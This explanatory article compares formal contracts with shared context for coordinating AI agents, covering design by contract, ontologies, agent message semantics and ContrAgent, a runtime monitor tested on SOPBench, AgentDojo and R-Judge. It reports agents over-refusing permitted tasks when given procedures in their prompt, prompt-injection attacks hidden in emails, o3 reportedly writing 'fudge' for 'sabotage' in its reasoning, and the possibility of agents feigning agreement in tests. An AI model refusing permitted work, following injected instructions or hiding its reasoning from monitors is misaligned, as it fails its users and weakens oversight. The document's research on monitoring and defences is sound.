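# Formal contracts and shared context as ways to coordinate AI agents

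## Two ways for AI agents to agree on what each will do

AI agents are programs that choose actions and carry them out through tools such as a code editor, a web browser or a payment service. Most now run on a large language model. When several agents work on one task, they have to coordinate so that their actions fit together. One way is for the agents, or the people who set them up, to write down what each will do in a formal contract, which is an agreement in a language exact enough for a program to check whether the parties keep it. The other is for each agent to infer what the others will do from shared context, which covers the instructions, conversation and files that all of them can see, the record of what each has done so far, and the habits they have in common from training.

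Suppose two agents each write half of a Python program that keeps customer records. One agent's code stores the records in a list. The other agent's code looks up a customer by ID, which works only if the records are in a dictionary, a Python structure that stores each value under a key. A reviewer who saw only one half would find no error in it, but the combined program fails at the first lookup. The agents needed to agree on how to store the records, and each decided separately. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) starts from a clash of this kind and builds an experiment on it.

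One sentence in the instructions might have prevented this. Much of the disagreement over contracts for agents is about how much more than that is worth adding.

### What an agent can know about its partners

Programmers have joined components written by strangers for decades. An ordinary component's code settles its behavior before it runs, so anyone with access can read the code to learn what it will do. An agent's code does not settle its behavior in this way. In the position paper *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) describes an agent by four parts: a goal, a memory, an interface to its environment, and a "policy generator", which works out courses of action while the agent runs. A language model that keeps no memory between calls is not an agent by this definition, and neither is a robot that follows a fixed path. Foster offers the four parts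 as a conceptual breakdown and leaves a rigorous model to later work, but the policy generator explains why agreements matter more between agents than between ordinary programs. A partner cannot inspect a plan that the agent has yet to make, so it has to rely on a promise or a guess.

*Agent Contracts* (2026), which proposes contracts that cap what an agent may spend, draws on earlier research that sorts the basic coordination problems into competition for shared resources, links between a producer and a consumer, and actions that must happen at the same time. The list and the dictionary are a producer-consumer problem, since one half of the program makes what the other half uses. The Contract Net Protocol of 1980 already used contracts to coordinate machines. A machine with a task to hand out announced it, other machines bid, and the first machine awarded a contract. That protocol settled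 who would do a job, while most recent work on contracts for agents deals with the conditions under which the job counts as done.

### Four degrees of explicitness

Agents have many options between saying nothing and signing a formal contract. The store of customer records can illustrate four degrees worth distinguishing.

At the lowest degree, the agreement is an unstated habit. Two copies of the same model may both choose a dictionary because training has made that their usual choice for such a job. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on coordination games without letting them communicate. The models often matched or outperformed people by using focal points, which are solutions that stand out to every participant. The study cautions against assuming that what stands out to a model also stands out to a person.

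Written prose comes next. It can be as specific as "Keep the records in a dictionary, with the customer ID as the key" or as general as the shared statement of coordination principles that *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) gives to independently developed agents. Prose can express nearly anything people can describe, but each agent interprets the words for itself. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the meaning of such messages can drift over several rounds of exchange even though no single step contains an obvious error. Instructions also leave gaps. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) concludes that "prompts are not durable contracts" and gives the example of an agent told to "modernize this service", which does not know which behavior to preserve or which tests the result must pass.

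A typed message format specifies the name of each field in a message and the kind of value it may hold, such as a whole number for the ID or text for the email address. A program can then reject a message that lacks a field. Davis, writing on GitHub's blog in February 2026, reports that workflows with several agents often fail early because field names change and data types do not match, and recommends strict formats at every boundary. Checking messages against such a format would have caught the list, but not a well-formed record that an agent had filed under the wrong customer's ID.

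For that, the agreement needs clauses, which are single conditions that a machine can check. Clauses can relate values to one another and to events. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), a contract consists of a vocabulary, an assumption (what the agent may rely on) and a guarantee (what it must deliver if the assumption holds). In one example, if a policy service supplies valid authorization, the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. A message format can require the refund to be a number, whereas the clause compares that number with the limit. In a much larger case from mathematics, Anthropic had its model Claude prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that comes with a program for checking proofs. Over eleven days, a team of agents working in parallel wrote formal statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. An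 agent that needs a result in such a project can use its statement and let the program check the proof.

An agreement can be explicit without being formal. It is explicit once somebody has put it where all parties can read it, whereas formality depends on the language used. Van Lamsweerde (2000), in *Formal Specification*, calls a specification, meaning a statement of what a system must do, formal if its language has rules for which sentences are well formed, what they mean, and what further facts can be inferred from them. He adds that people often confuse "formal" with "precise", although formal implies precise and not the reverse. The sentence about the dictionary is explicit and quite precise, but it is in plain English and therefore not formal. Van Lamsweerde also recognizes semi-formal notations, which declare the objects in a system but do not formalize the properties those objects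 must have. Typed message formats seem to fall roughly into this category.

Chacón Sartori's experiment varied how much detail the agents' documentation contained, so its results concern explicitness, not formality. To show that formality caused an improvement, an experimenter would have to give two groups of agents the same information and vary only whether it is written in formal language.

### A contract for one operation

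Suppose the two agents agree to use a dictionary called *records*, and one of them will write an operation, *add*, that puts a new record *r* into it. A contract for *add* could read as follows.

```
add(r)
  precondition    r.id is not yet a key in records
  postcondition   records[r.id] = r
                  size of records = old size + 1

invariant         for every key k in records:  records[k].id = k
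```

The precondition, which must hold before the operation starts, rules out a second record with the same ID. The postcondition, which must hold when the operation ends, requires the record to be in its place and the store to have grown by one. The invariant must hold before and after every operation on the store. The agent writing the lookup relies on the invariant most, because it guarantees that any record under key 7 is the record of customer 7.

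These lines also show how literal a contract is. An *add* that inserted the new record correctly but blanked the email address in all the others would satisfy every clause. To exclude it, the contract must also state that all other records stay as they were, which human colleagues would take for granted. Van Lamsweerde says a good specification language should spare its users from having to spell out that "nothing else changes".

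The notation comes from *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969), which credits the underlying treatment to Robert Floyd. Hoare wrote P{Q}R, where P is the precondition, Q the program and R the result. This means that if P is true before Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. It does not guarantee that Q will finish, so an *add* that runs forever does not violate it. Hoare also gave a rule for joining programs. If Q₁ turns P into R₁, and Q₂ turns R₁ into R, then Q₁ followed by Q₂ turns P into R. Whoever writes Q₁ need only agree with whoever writes Q₂ on R₁, the condition in the middle, which the two agents with the list and the dictionary failed to do.

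Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, turned this logic into a working method, which he built into the programming language Eiffel. He modeled it on commercial contracts. For example, a courier in Paris agrees to deliver a package within four hours, and the customer agrees to pay 100 francs and to hand over a package of no more than 5 kilograms. Each side's obligation is the other side's benefit. In software, the customer is the code that calls an operation, and the courier is the operation itself. A broken precondition means a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition means a bug in the operation. Meyer wanted such a contract wherever two elements meet, an "explicit roster of mutual obligation and benefits", as Venners quotes from one of Meyer's books in *Design by Contract*, an interview with him.

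Some of Meyer's rules carry over to agents almost unchanged. A supplier may subcontract its work, but the subcontractor may not demand more of the client or deliver less than the original contract promised. If an agent passes *add* to a helper that refuses records without a phone number, it has broken its contract with the caller. Other rules carry over badly. Meyer noted that preconditions become hard to rely on when programs run in parallel. If one agent checks that ID 7 is free and another takes it before the first calls *add*, the call violates a precondition that the first agent had checked. Agents that work side by side often have this problem, unless something reserves the ID between the check and the call.

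Meyer also had a No Hidden Clauses rule, which bars a supplier from imposing requirements beyond those in the contract. He made an exception for general laws and common business practice, which he treated as part of every contract even if the text doesn't repeat them. So the method allowed for shared context from early on.

### The case for contracts

With a contract, an agent does not have to guess what another agent will do. The agent that writes the lookup can rely on the invariant without knowing which model wrote *add*, what instructions that model had, or what habits it learned in training. This matters most when the parties have different owners. In the scheme of *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a client and a provider sign the same formal contract and leave its enforcement to a third party that both trust. The third party can hold the payment until the agent proves that it has completed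 the agreed work, then release the money without asking the client again. Neither side has to trust the other's intentions, because the client cannot withhold money it owes and the provider cannot collect early. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* also states that enforcement does not repair an agreement whose terms are wrong.

Two position papers from 2026 argue that agents need contracts as a matter of basic design. Foster starts from protocols, which specify how an agent calls a service. He wants contracts to add what the agent may do, what each action costs and changes, whether anyone can undo it, and on whose authority the agent acts. He takes preconditions, postconditions and invariants from Meyer but thinks they need extending, because the effect of an agent's action may depend on facts that the agent cannot observe. He also stresses that when a team of agents fails, automatic methods for finding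 the responsible agent and the decisive mistake remain unreliable, even with the best models. A contract that states who was responsible for what would at least narrow the search. Foster's paper sets out a research program and reports no experiments. He concedes that an agent with a contract must still judge whether calling a service serves its goal.

*Position: Multi-Agent Explainability Needs Contracts Before Methods* (2026) arrives at contracts from a different problem, how to explain what a group of agents did. Explaining a deviation requires knowing what the agents should have done, so the paper proposes recording this in an "Agent Contract", with obligations, permissions, prohibitions, criteria for a violation and chains of accountability. Its survey of 2,381 papers on multi-agent systems found that 65% do not specify whom an explanation is for and 99% do not address whether anyone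 could audit it. These figures show a gap in the research literature, but not that agents with contracts coordinate better. One could also write most of an Agent Contract in careful English, so the argument supports explicit agreements more strongly than formal ones.

### The case for shared context

Shared context needs no drafting because the task description, files and conversation already exist, and agents built on language models can use them immediately. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* emphasizes that such agents can coordinate from a textual description of their environment with no training on the task, whereas earlier learning agents needed many practice interactions. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) made sharing context the first principle for building agents at the company Cognition.

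Shared context also helps in cases that nobody foresaw. The contract for *add* doesn't cover what to do when two customers turn out to be the same person, or when a record arrives from an old system without an ID. An agent that knows what the records are for can propose something sensible in both cases. If the purpose changes halfway through the job, a message to the other agents may be enough, whereas someone would have to amend a contract, and the checking program would keep enforcing the old terms until they did. But an agent can be wrong about what is shared. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that agents directing other agents assume a common state that does not exist.

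The people who write a contract must also rely on shared context. Van Lamsweerde observes that no specification starts out formal. The parties first have to use natural language, which they all understand, to work out what they want, and a formal text has no meaning until somebody has explained, informally but precisely, what its terms refer to. The contract for *add* needs such an explanation too, because its clauses don't specify whether a "customer" is a person, a household or an account.

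## How symbol definitions fix what a contract says

A program can check every clause of the contract for *add* by comparing the values stored under certain names. It has no access to what the names stand for, such as what a customer is. Logicians deal with this by separating a formula from its interpretation.

A formal contract is written in a language that fixes the meaning of logical symbols, such as "and", "not" and "=", for every contract. The remaining names, such as *records* or *spent*, form the contract's vocabulary. An interpretation specifies what each of these names stands for. For a quantity that changes over time, it gives a rule for computing the value from the current state, which is everything on record at that moment. A clause is true or false only under an interpretation. For example, the clause *spent ≤ 2000* is true in a state *s* under an interpretation *I* exactly when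 the value of *spent* in *s*, computed by the rule in *I*, is at most 2000.

### One log, two verdicts

In a constructed example, a company lets agents book travel under a contract with the clause *spent ≤ 2000*, in dollars. The log lists 1400 in settled charges, 500 in pending charges and 150 in booking fees, which the company owes on top of the charges.

| What "spent" means | Value | *spent ≤ 2000* |
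|---|---|---|
| settled charges | 1400 | true |
| settled and pending charges | 1900 | true |
| settled and pending charges, plus fees | 2050 | false |

All three meanings are ordinary English, and the arithmetic in each row is correct. Suppose two agents share the budget. The first counts only settled charges, so it believes 600 is left and books a hotel for 300. Its check still passes because the new charge is pending. A few days later the bank settles both pending charges, the settled total rises to 2200, and the clause becomes false while neither agent is acting. The second agent, which counts everything, would have refused the hotel. Running the check more often would not have helped, because the agents disagree about which charges to count.

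The right meaning depends on what the limit is for. If the company never wants to owe more than 2000, the limit must include pending charges and fees.

### Definitions, axioms and undefined terms

Suppose the company settles the matter by writing *spent = settled + pending + fees*. This definition names something the vocabulary could already express, so anyone could delete it and write out the sum wherever *spent* occurs. The contract would be longer but mean the same thing. An axiom, by contrast, adds a claim, such as *fees ≤ 100*. *An Axiomatic Semantics for RDF, RDF-S, and DAML+OIL* (2001) uses axioms to give exact meanings to three early languages for describing data on the web. It translates statements in these languages into logic, then adds axioms that restrict how anyone may interpret the names.

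A false axiom can let an agent prove a false clause. In the example, settled and pending charges come to 1900, so with the axiom *fees ≤ 100* an agent can prove that *spent* is at most 2000. Every step of the proof is valid, but the fees are actually 150 and the total is 2050. If two axioms contradict each other, an agent can prove any clause. A reviewer therefore has to read the definitions to learn what the contract is about, and the axioms to learn what is assumed without proof. Axioms can also look like parts of definitions. In "Spent is the total that finance has approved, which never exceeds the budget", the words after the comma are a claim about the total.

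The definition of *spent* uses three more names, which also need definitions. A settled charge might be a charge with the status "settled", and a charge might be an entry in the card issuer's records. Each definition can only use names that already have a meaning, so the most basic terms must get theirs from outside the contract. Often the source is a set of data, such as the card issuer's records as they stand at midnight. It can also be a measurement with a stated instrument and unit. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a mismatch in units. If neither data nor a measurement can settle what a term means, the contract can name a judge.

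Judges are mostly useful for vague terms. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a term has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where it has one meaning with unclear boundaries. "Spent" is ambiguous, and a definition resolves it by picking a meaning. "A suitable hotel" is vague. The company could define it as a hotel within two kilometers of the meeting for at most 200 a night, but that would rule out an excellent one at 201. Or it could let a judge decide, such as the traveler's manager. If the judge is a language model, the contract should specify which model and with what instructions, since a different model may judge the same hotel differently.

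### What a proof leaves out

On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar had picked up the rising moon. The people assessing the threat did not believe the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argues that there is no reason to think a proof that the warning system was correct would have prevented the false alarm.

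Smith's argument starts from how people build software. They form a model of the problem, which keeps some features of the world and ignores the rest, and they write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. A proof of correctness shows that any system that obeys the program satisfies the specification. Smith wants to call this "relative consistency" instead of correctness, because the proof compares two descriptions and doesn't show whether the model fits the world. If the designers' model of the sky had left out the moon, their specification would have left it out too, and the proof could still have succeeded.

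Interpreting a contract's symbols does not guarantee that the contract describes what actually happened. Smith points out that model theory, the branch of logic that studies interpretations, relates descriptions to models but not models to the world. In the travel example, the interpretation ties *spent* to entries in a log. If an agent incurs a charge that isn't logged, the clause can be true of the log even though the company owes more than 2000. A scheme such as Proof-Carrying Contracts has to establish separately that its records match events.

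A specification can also miss what its writer wants, as the contract for *add* did. Smith imagines a program that must factor a number C by producing A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. The programmer then forbids 1, but a program that returns −1 and −14 meets the new specification. Everyday objects are even harder to specify. A buyer might specify a refrigerator's temperature, power consumption, price and volume, but forget to require that it not fling projectiles when the door opens. The specification also wouldn't cover a customer who puts a running toaster inside and complains about the temperature. The programs of 1985 lacked the common sense to fill such gaps. Agents built on language models have a good deal of it, but a program that checks clauses still has none.

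Some of what Smith wrote is out of date, such as his estimate that proofs could handle programs of up to several hundred lines. Agents now produce far longer proofs, including Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But his argument does not depend on length. He treats mathematics as a special case because its subject matter already consists of models and abstract structures. Success in mathematics carries over to refunds and hotel bookings only to the extent that someone has modeled them well. Even in a Lean project, people must check that the formal definitions match the intended concepts. The software safety researcher Nancy Leveson made the same point in a 2020 column, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, where she wrote that virtually all software-related accidents "stem from unsafe requirements".

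Smith saw some value in proofs, because trying to prove something forces people to spell out their model, and they often find mistakes on the way. He also thought that some areas are easy to model, such as warehouse inventories, where the relevant objects and properties are clear in advance. Negotiation is hard to model. By this standard, a formal contract is well suited to a spending limit but poorly suited to a requirement like "treat the customer fairly."

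### Keeping definitions the same

A definition coordinates two agents only if both use it. Researchers worked on this problem long before language models. Around 1990, the American defense research agency ARPA launched the Knowledge Sharing Effort to let knowledge-based systems from different builders share knowledge. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) recounts that the project's participants concluded that agents need one language for representing knowledge, another for defining terms and a third for exchanging messages.

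The first became the Knowledge Interchange Format (KIF), which can express any sentence of first-order logic. Genesereth and Fikes (1992) emphasize in *Knowledge Interchange Format, Version 3.0 Reference Manual* that a reader can understand a KIF expression without referring to a program that processes it. A contract needs this property because otherwise a clause would mean whatever one party's software did with it.

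Researchers wrote these definitions as ontologies. *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (Gruber, 1993) describes an ontology as a specification of the vocabulary of a shared subject, which defines its classes, relations, functions and other objects. Gruber's system, Ontolingua, translated ontologies between different ways of representing knowledge so that each builder could keep their own software. Agents that adopt an ontology agree to use the vocabulary consistently with it, though they need not know everything that follows from it. *What is an Ontology?*, drawing on Gruber, calls this agreement an ontological commitment.

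Ontologies succeeded where a community had reason to maintain them. *Fetch.ai* (Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues, 2025) mentions SNOMED CT, which standardizes terms for diagnoses and treatments, and Schema.org, which websites use to label products, events and addresses. Most current agents communicate without an ontology. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 communication protocols for agents, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects them to each other. Most have increasingly mature support for delivering messages and checking their format, but few let agents clarify a request or confirm that they understand it the same way. If an agent receives a valid request to book a flight to Springfield, most of the protocols have no step for asking which Springfield. *From Multi-Agent Systems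 and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) notes that under MCP and A2A a language model interprets the descriptions of what tools and agents can do. The message format is therefore formal, but the meaning of its fields still depends on shared context.

*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello et al., 2025) proposes that agents agree on definitions before they start work. One agent lists the sets of definitions it supports, each with a name and version number, such as version 2.1 of a travel vocabulary. The other selects one, and both lock it for the rest of the session. The receiver checks every later message against the locked set. If the set requires an airport code but the request gives only "New York", the software sends back a query about that one field.

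Fleming and colleagues tested the checking step with two language models. On ambiguous flight requests, Claude Sonnet got 72% right with the definitions, 67% when it could ask questions in its own words, and 0% when it had to guess. On ambiguous general-knowledge questions, it got 52%, 44% and 35%. The researchers then hid the list of possible meanings but kept the procedure for asking. Accuracy on a sample of the general-knowledge questions fell from 51% to 35%, barely better than guessing, but stayed at 72% on the flight requests. Apparently a model can detect without the list that a traveler has not named an airline, but needs the list to detect that a question has several readings. The simulated partner always answered correctly, and each test ran only once. The experiment also didn't compare agents that had locked the same version with agents that had not, so the case for locking rests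 on argument rather than test results.

Somebody can change a file without changing its version number. Parties can identify the file more reliably by a content hash, a short string that a program computes from the file's exact contents. Changing even one character changes the hash, so two agents can check whether their files match by comparing hashes instead of exchanging the files. The hash has to cover every other file that the definitions refer to. Even then, matching hashes don't ensure that agents get the same values for terms that depend on outside records. Two agents may hold identical definitions of *spent* but get different totals because they read the card issuer's records a day apart.

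### What a message commits its sender to

Agents also need to agree on what it means to send a message. If one agent tells another "I agree to deliver the box", has it made a promise, or has it only described its plans? The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body of companies and universities, tried to settle such questions with a library of 22 message types. FIPA (2002) defined each type by what the sender believes and intends. Agent *i* may inform agent *j* of a statement φ only if

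```
B_i φ  ∧  ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
```

Here *B_i φ* means *i* believes φ. *Bif_j φ* means *j* already has a belief about whether φ is true, and *Uif_j φ* means *j* leans one way without being sure. So the sender, *i*, must believe what it tells the receiver, *j*, and must not think *j* already has a view. The message is meant to make *j* believe φ, but whether it does depends on how far *j* trusts *i*.

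FIPA defined the other message types in terms of a few basic ones. Agreeing to a request, for example, means informing the other agent that one intends to carry it out once a certain condition holds. An agent that agrees and changes its mind an hour later has not violated the definition, because it had the intention when it sent the message. The definition therefore gives little protection to a partner that relied on the request being carried out.

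Outsiders also cannot check whether an agent meets the definition. *A New Semantics for the FIPA Agent Communication Language* observes that because agents are autonomous, nobody can in general determine their beliefs and intentions from outside. FIPA assumed that senders are sincere, and its standard did not cover cases where an agent might not want to be, for instance to protect confidential information. Many language models write out their reasoning, but this does not solve the problem. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that OpenAI's model o3 consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its reasoning. FIPA's messages also had a slot for the name of an ontology, but Fleming and colleagues object that this was only a label, with no procedure for agents whose ontologies differed.

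The computer scientist Munindar Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. In a commitment C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), the debtor owes it to the creditor that if the antecedent comes true, the consequent will too. This resembles the assumption and guarantee of a contract, but it also specifies who owes the result to whom. In the course material *Service-Oriented Computing* (Singh, 2019), a buyer commits to a seller to pay if the goods arrive. Once they arrive, the commitment becomes unconditional. The buyer then satisfies it by paying or violates it by never paying. If the goods never arrive and the buyer never pays, the commitment expires. An outsider can follow all of this from records of deliveries and payments, without knowing what either party believed.

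*Cupid* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) expresses commitments in a language that runs on ordinary databases. Each kind of event, such as a quote, payment or shipment, has its own table with timestamps, and a query finds the commitments in a given state. The query for violations, for instance, selects commitments whose antecedent came true but whose consequent did not follow in time. A merchant who promises delivery without a deadline never violates the promise, because they can always still deliver.

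Chopra and Singh also show how easily a formal commitment can go wrong. In their example, several formulas look like reasonable translations of a merchant's promise to deliver once the customer pays. "For every price and every item, if the customer pays the price, the merchant delivers the item" obliges the merchant to deliver every item there is after a single payment. With "some item" in place of "every item", the merchant can send anything. If the payment names the item, both problems disappear, but the customer can choose the price. The version that works refers back to an offer in which the merchant has fixed the item and the price.

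*A New Semantics for the FIPA Agent Communication Language* acknowledges that outsiders can fully verify commitments, but says that commitments were insufficiently formalized. *Cupid* defines each state of a commitment exactly, but it cannot define what the database tables mean. The people who set up the database must decide, for example, whether a parcel left with a neighbor belongs in the table of deliveries.

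### Do language-model agents use terms alike?

Defining every term takes a lot of work, and it would be unnecessary if language models already understood words in the same way. Recent measurements suggest that models agree with each other more than they agree with people. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) compared how three leading models and human reviewers chose the dictionary sense of words in 307 difficult cases, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With finely divided senses, kappa was 0.788 among the models, 0.600 among the reviewers, and 0.549 between models and reviewers. With broader senses, it rose to 0.932 among the models and to about 0.81 both among the reviewers and between models and reviewers. In one case, all three models read "negotiation" as a discussion meant to produce an agreement, and the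 experts rejected that reading. A team of agents could share such a mistake and coordinate smoothly on something the contract's author didn't mean.

*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) found that agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and people on Reddit used the same words in measurably different contexts, even in communities on the same topics. This is weaker evidence that the words differ in meaning, since people can talk about grief in different ways and still refer to the same thing.

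A single agent may also react differently to two wordings of the same request. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) tested agents built on ten language models with about 11,150 variants of 1,530 questions. The rate of inconsistent answers was 19.69 percentage points higher for paraphrases and synonyms than for changes in order or formatting, though both kinds of change were equally severe by the paper's measure. The agents' first action usually stayed the same and their reasoning diverged from the second step on, so a supervisor who watched only the start would miss the difference. These were benchmark questions, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning slightly, but the result is still a reason to use one word for one thing throughout a contract. An agent that reads "spent" in one clause and "used" in another may treat them as different quantities.

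Schoenegger and colleagues suggest testing agents on each term before relying on it. In their example, one agent tells another to flag "high-risk" cases. If the first means any cause for concern and the second only severe ones, threats go unflagged and both believe they are following the same policy. To prevent this, the test presents both agents with the same events and asks whether the term applies. Each answers yes, no or neutral, and a public ledger records the answers. If both gave a definite answer on *k* events and contradicted each other on *c* of them, the observed rate is *p = c/k*. Because a small sample can mislead, the test uses an upper bound on the true rate:

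```
u = ( p + z²/2k + z·√( p(1−p)/k + z²/4k² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/k )
```

The number *z* depends on the desired confidence and is about 1.645 for 95%. A term passes if *u* is below a chosen limit and both agents gave definite answers often enough. With a limit of 5%, a term on which the agents never contradict each other needs at least 52 comparisons to pass. Two contradictions in 100 comparisons give a bound of about 5.9%, which is too high. The bound is an approximation, although Schoenegger and colleagues present it as a guarantee. A pair whose true contradiction rate is just above 5% would get through 52 comparisons without a contradiction about 7% of the time, slightly more often than the intended 5%.

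When the agents must agree on a decision, they then use only the terms that passed. In simulations with six terms and moderately different agents, this reduced disagreement from 7.4% to 2.1%. When the agents' policies differed at random, no term passed in 95 of 100 runs, which is correct but leaves the agents with no shared terms. Schoenegger and colleagues also trained two copies of a small language model on differently labeled examples of content moderation. Disagreement fell from 5.3% to 2.6%, but only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. The terms that failed included "harmful" and "spam", which moderators need. When a necessary term fails, the agents must define it, or one of them must adopt the other's usage and retake the test.

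Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the method. Two agents may agree on "high" and on "risk" and still differ on "high-risk". An agent could feign agreement during the test. An update to either model can make the results obsolete, so the agents have to repeat the test from time to time. The results also depend heavily on the choice of events. If the test for "spent" used only logs without pending charges or fees, an agent that counts only settled charges and one that counts everything would give the same answer every time, and the term would pass.

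## Checking a contract while agents run

A program can check a spending limit by looking up a total. But many agreements between agents depend on the order of actions, such as the rule that an agent may issue a refund only after it has checked the customer's identity. The refund call looks the same whether or not the check took place, so a program needs the trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and their results, to test this rule. A runtime monitor is a program that reads a trace as it grows and tests the contract's clauses against it.

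### From a clause to a verdict

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* presents ContrAgent, a system that builds monitors from contracts written in temporal logic. This logic adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". G means "always", F means "eventually", X means "at the next action" and U means "until". An invented contract for refunds could read as follows.

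```
vocabulary   refund     the agent calls issue_refund
             verified   the identity service answers "verified"
             outage     the identity service answers "unavailable"

assumption   G ¬outage
guarantee    (¬refund U verified)  ∨  G ¬refund
```

A session satisfies the guarantee if the agent issues no refund until the service has verified the customer, or issues no refund at all. The paper's own refund rule requires only a call to the checking tool, whatever the result. Here, *verified* requires the customer to pass the check, so a customer who fails gets no refund.

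A program can evaluate each name in the vocabulary without a language model, by testing whether the agent called a certain tool, whether an argument or result matches a pattern, or whether a count or amount stays within a limit. A monitor then tracks the guarantee as a machine with three states: waiting, kept and broken. It starts in "waiting". A verification moves it to "kept", a refund moves it to "broken", and any other call leaves it in "waiting". Once it reaches "kept" or "broken", it stays there. The monitor stores only the current state, not the whole trace, so a long session does not slow it down.

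A second machine tracks the assumption, and the two machines together determine one of three verdicts. IDLE means that the assumption has failed and nothing the agent or its environment does later can restore it. It does not mean that nothing has happened yet. FAIL means that the guarantee has failed for good but the assumption has not. ACTIVE covers every other case, including those where the agent still has duties to fulfill.

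In the following trace, an agent tries to issue a refund too early.

| Call | Answer | Guarantee | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. look_up_order | order found | waiting | ACTIVE |
| 2. issue_refund | none, the monitor blocks the call | broken | FAIL |
| 3. check_identity | "verified" | kept | ACTIVE |
| 4. issue_refund | money sent | kept | ACTIVE |
| 5. send_receipt | receipt sent | kept | ACTIVE |

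ContrAgent evaluates call 2 before the tool runs. It blocks the call and removes it from the monitored trace, which returns the guarantee to "waiting". It tells the agent which rule it was about to break and what to do first. A contract can also redirect such a call to a safer tool or pass it to a person.

ContrAgent can also replay recordings of unsupervised runs. If the refund in call 2 had gone through, the verdict would have stayed at FAIL, because a later identity check cannot undo the failure. Under the definitions, the verdict changes from FAIL to IDLE only if the assumption fails for good, which happens here if the identity service answers call 3 with "unavailable". The contract then excuses a refund that the agent issued before the outage. To avoid this, the contract's writer can drop the assumption and write the exception into the guarantee, for example by allowing refunds once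 the service has verified the customer or reported an outage.

ContrAgent supervises one agent at a time and treats the actions of all other agents as part of that agent's environment, unlike typed sessions, which fix the order of messages among all parties. An assumption can therefore cover what the agent relies on other agents to do. The paper leaves splitting one contract among several agents to future work.

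### How well ContrAgent works

The paper tests ContrAgent on four benchmarks, one of which, SOPBench, involves supervising live agents. Its tasks come from seven areas of customer service, such as banking and libraries, each with a written operating procedure that permits some requests and forbids others. The researchers ran 40 tasks per area with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and averaged three trials.

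| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| no procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

Agents with the procedure in their prompt refused many requests they should have granted, and did so more often as procedures grew longer. When a procedure had ten or more conditions, they completed only 18% of permitted tasks. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

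These results favor a machine-checked contract over the same procedure in prose, but the two groups of agents also received the rules differently. ContrAgent's agents received a rule only when they were about to break it, and a prose reminder at that moment might have had some of the same effect.

ContrAgent detected 75.1% of the 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs that contained violations. Correcting the most influential observation in the data raised this only to 75.4%, so the paper attributes the remaining misses to rules that the contracts did not cover.

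AgentDojo tests whether attackers can steer an agent with instructions hidden in emails and other data. ContrAgent replayed recorded attacks on 22 models and blocked tool calls whose target, such as a payee, came from that data and was not among the task's legitimate targets. This cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. The legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a company would not have for a new request.

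R-Judge is a set of 571 recorded runs, 301 of them unsafe. ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe runs, and 97% of its alarms were correct. Its combined score on these two measures was 91.8%, compared with about 89% for people. A system that uses a language model as a judge did better.

The fourth benchmark, τ²-bench, normally scores only whether an agent leaves the database in the right final state. Claude 3.7 did so in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the area. When the researchers also required it to follow 37 rules from the written policies, the figure fell to zero in every area. Most of the drop came from one rule, which forbids an agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figures were 59%, 26% and 19%. Readers of such a score need to know which rules produced it and whether those rules matter.

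### Why a monitor cannot make an agent finish

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) worked out which policies a program can enforce by monitoring a run. As Basin and colleagues (2012) summarize the result, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens. If a run violates a safety property, some finite prefix of its trace already shows the violation, and nothing later in the run can undo it.

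A monitor must decide whether to stop a run from what has happened so far. If the contract says "no refund before verification", the monitor can act at the first premature refund, which proves a violation. But no finite trace can prove a violation of "the agent eventually finishes the task", because the agent might still finish with its next call, and stopping it would ensure that the task stays unfinished.

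A deadline turns the second rule into a safety property. If the agent must finish within 20 calls, a trace of 20 calls without a result proves a violation. But a deadline is more useful for detecting failure than for preventing it. A monitor could avoid a formal violation by stopping the agent before the twentieth call, but the task would still be unfinished. If the deadline is a time of day, stopping the agent doesn't prevent even the formal violation, because the deadline still passes.

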